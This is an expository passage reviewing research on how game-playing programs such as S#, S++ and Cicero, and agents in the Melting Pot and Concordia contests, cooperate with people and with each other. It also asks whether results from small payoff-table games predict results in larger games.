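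S# starts with a high aspiration level, so apart from an opening move or two, it initially rules out the safe arrangement and tries either to take turns with the squares or to keep them for itself. Silent people tend to start with the safe arrangement, so the two sides clash until S#'s aspiration level falls far enough, which can take more than 15 rounds. In Oudah and colleagues' 51-round matches, silent S++ and its partners settled on the safe arrangement about as often as two people did. Match length probably explains much of the difference, although the experiments also differed in other ways.

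This experiment also shows that S# could roughly match people's earnings while being much worse at cooperating. S# earned about what a human partner did because it often got its way by bullying, but participants earned only about half as much with it as with another person. S# would have tied with people again by the standard of the 2014 study, which compared earnings.

Both sides benefited when the robot announced its strategy. People's earnings rose from $0.46 to $0.76 a round, and the robot's rose from $0.76 to $1.04. They still disagreed about what was fair. In 12 of 22 matches where the robot could announce its strategy, it proposed that it should always get the squares. People proposed this for themselves in four.

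### Melting Pot and Concordia

Two larger tests cover many more situations, but neither includes people. Melting Pot is a collection of simulated worlds for testing groups of learning programs. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes games for two to sixteen players, most with around eight. Each test puts the programs in a world they may already know from training, but with new partners. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that the programs typically also play with familiar partners from the group under test.

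The programs aren't allowed to learn during the test, so it measures whether the habits they formed in training work well with strangers. S++, by contrast, has to learn about one partner over dozens of rounds. A program could be good at one of these tasks without being good at the other.

A contest based on Melting Pot drew 23 teams. The organizers tested the final entries in 51 held-out scenarios and ran most entries 80 times in each. An entry's score was the average earnings of the team's own agents, on a scale where 0 matched the worst of a set of baseline programs and 1 matched the best.

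In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked whether high scores reflected an ability to cooperate. They labeled each scenario with the cooperative abilities it required, then used a statistical model to estimate how much of each ability an entry had. The top entries were more likely to score well in scenarios that required no cooperative ability, and some lower-scoring entries were better at particular kinds of cooperation. The winner used a hard-coded strategy tailored to particular worlds.

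These estimates depend on the accuracy of the labels, which Tešić and colleagues think need refining. But if the estimates are even roughly right, a program can do well across dozens of large games without being especially good at cooperating, so a varied test still needs to include games in which cooperation makes a difference.

Concordia is a similar project for agents built on language models. The agents describe in words what they want to do, and a "game master" program decides what happens. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 contest with five settings, including haggling, collective action by workers and the formation of a state. Contestants wrote only the code around the language model, such as a memory system, so nobody could win by using a better model.

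Each agent played in two kinds of group. In one, copies of the agent were in the majority, which tested whether they could keep cooperating when a few others behaved differently. In the other, the agent was a newcomer among players who followed another strategy, such as naive altruism, stubbornness or cooperating only with cooperators. The final evaluation used new scenarios, and the top five agents then played one another.

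The agents were moderately successful at negotiating but struggled when they had to persuade others or enforce norms. These weaknesses match what makes larger groups difficult. In a two-player game, an agent can enforce an arrangement by copying its partner's last move, but in a group it has to get others to agree on what counts as a violation and who should respond.

Smith and colleagues made the scoring manageable by dividing strategies into cooperative and uncooperative ones, and scored an agent by the share of players who ended up cooperating. They also chose settings in which an agent could do well only by finding ways for everyone to gain, and told contestants so. Agents still had to work out what cooperation meant in each setting, but unlike someone joining a real negotiation, they could assume it was worth seeking. The contest is also weak evidence about the much more capable models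 of late 2026.

In Diplomacy, by contrast, Cicero negotiated with people over many turns. Its success shows that a program containing a language model can do well with people in a large game of partly shared interests. But Cicero relied on records of people playing Diplomacy, so we can't infer from its results how a general-purpose model would do in a game without such records.

### Do small-game results predict large-game results?

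Programs' rankings can be compared across Crandall's two sets of tests, one with payoff tables and one with larger games. All the matches were between programs, and the ranks are by average payoff:

| Program | Two-by-two games, out of 25 programs (100 and 1,000 rounds) | Larger games, out of 10 programs (power network, maze and Block Game) |
|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Bully | 3, 2 | 9, 8, 5 |
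| Exp3 | 19, 23 | 5 (tied), 7, 4 |

S++ ranked first in both the small games and the three larger ones, which supports Crandall and colleagues' hope that its results would carry over to larger games. Bully fell from near the top in the small games to near the bottom in two of the larger ones. Game size may not explain the fall, because the rivals were also different and Bully depends on partners who give in to its demands. Even so, a high rank in small games did not guarantee a high rank in larger ones.

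The evidence from games with people is also mixed. In the maze, which has the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, the results resembled those from payoff-table games. Without talk, people and S++ both cooperated inconsistently, and talk helped both. In the 15-round Block Game, however, people without talk cooperated well with each other but badly with S#. In the payoff-table games, S# without talk had cooperated with people about as often as people cooperated with each other.

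Crandall and colleagues defend small games on the grounds that they capture the essence of the dilemmas people face in repeated interactions. Researchers can also cover all 144 types of two-by-two game, which is impossible for any interesting class of large games. The results are easier to interpret as well, because a program that defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma can't have done so by getting lost in a maze or overlooking a better set of blocks. The power network also supports this defense, because its 2,033 states reduce to a familiar exchange of favors backed by a familiar threat.

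But a payoff table shows the players that exchange from the start. In a larger game, they first have to find it and then recognize whether their partner has found it too. The silent pairs in the Block Game fell short at one of these steps. S++ finds such exchanges by computing them from an exact description of the game, which most real situations lack. Success in a small game is therefore evidence that a program can bargain over arrangements both players can see, but not that it can find those arrangements or make its intentions clear in a larger game.

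A failure in a small game is more informative than a success. If a program cannot sustain cooperation in a game with a four-cell payoff matrix, a larger game is unlikely to make cooperation easier. Regret minimizers defect against each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and CFR, which also minimizes regret, failed to cooperate in the power network and maze games.

The maze could provide a more direct test. Nobody in Oudah and colleagues' study played its four-cell equivalent, which has payoffs of 16, 7, 22 and 0. If the same people and programs played both versions, any difference in cooperation would come from the longer route to the same payoffs. Researchers could then enlarge the maze, hide part of it or add a third player, one change at a time, to find out when a program that does as well as people in the four-cell game starts to do worse than them.
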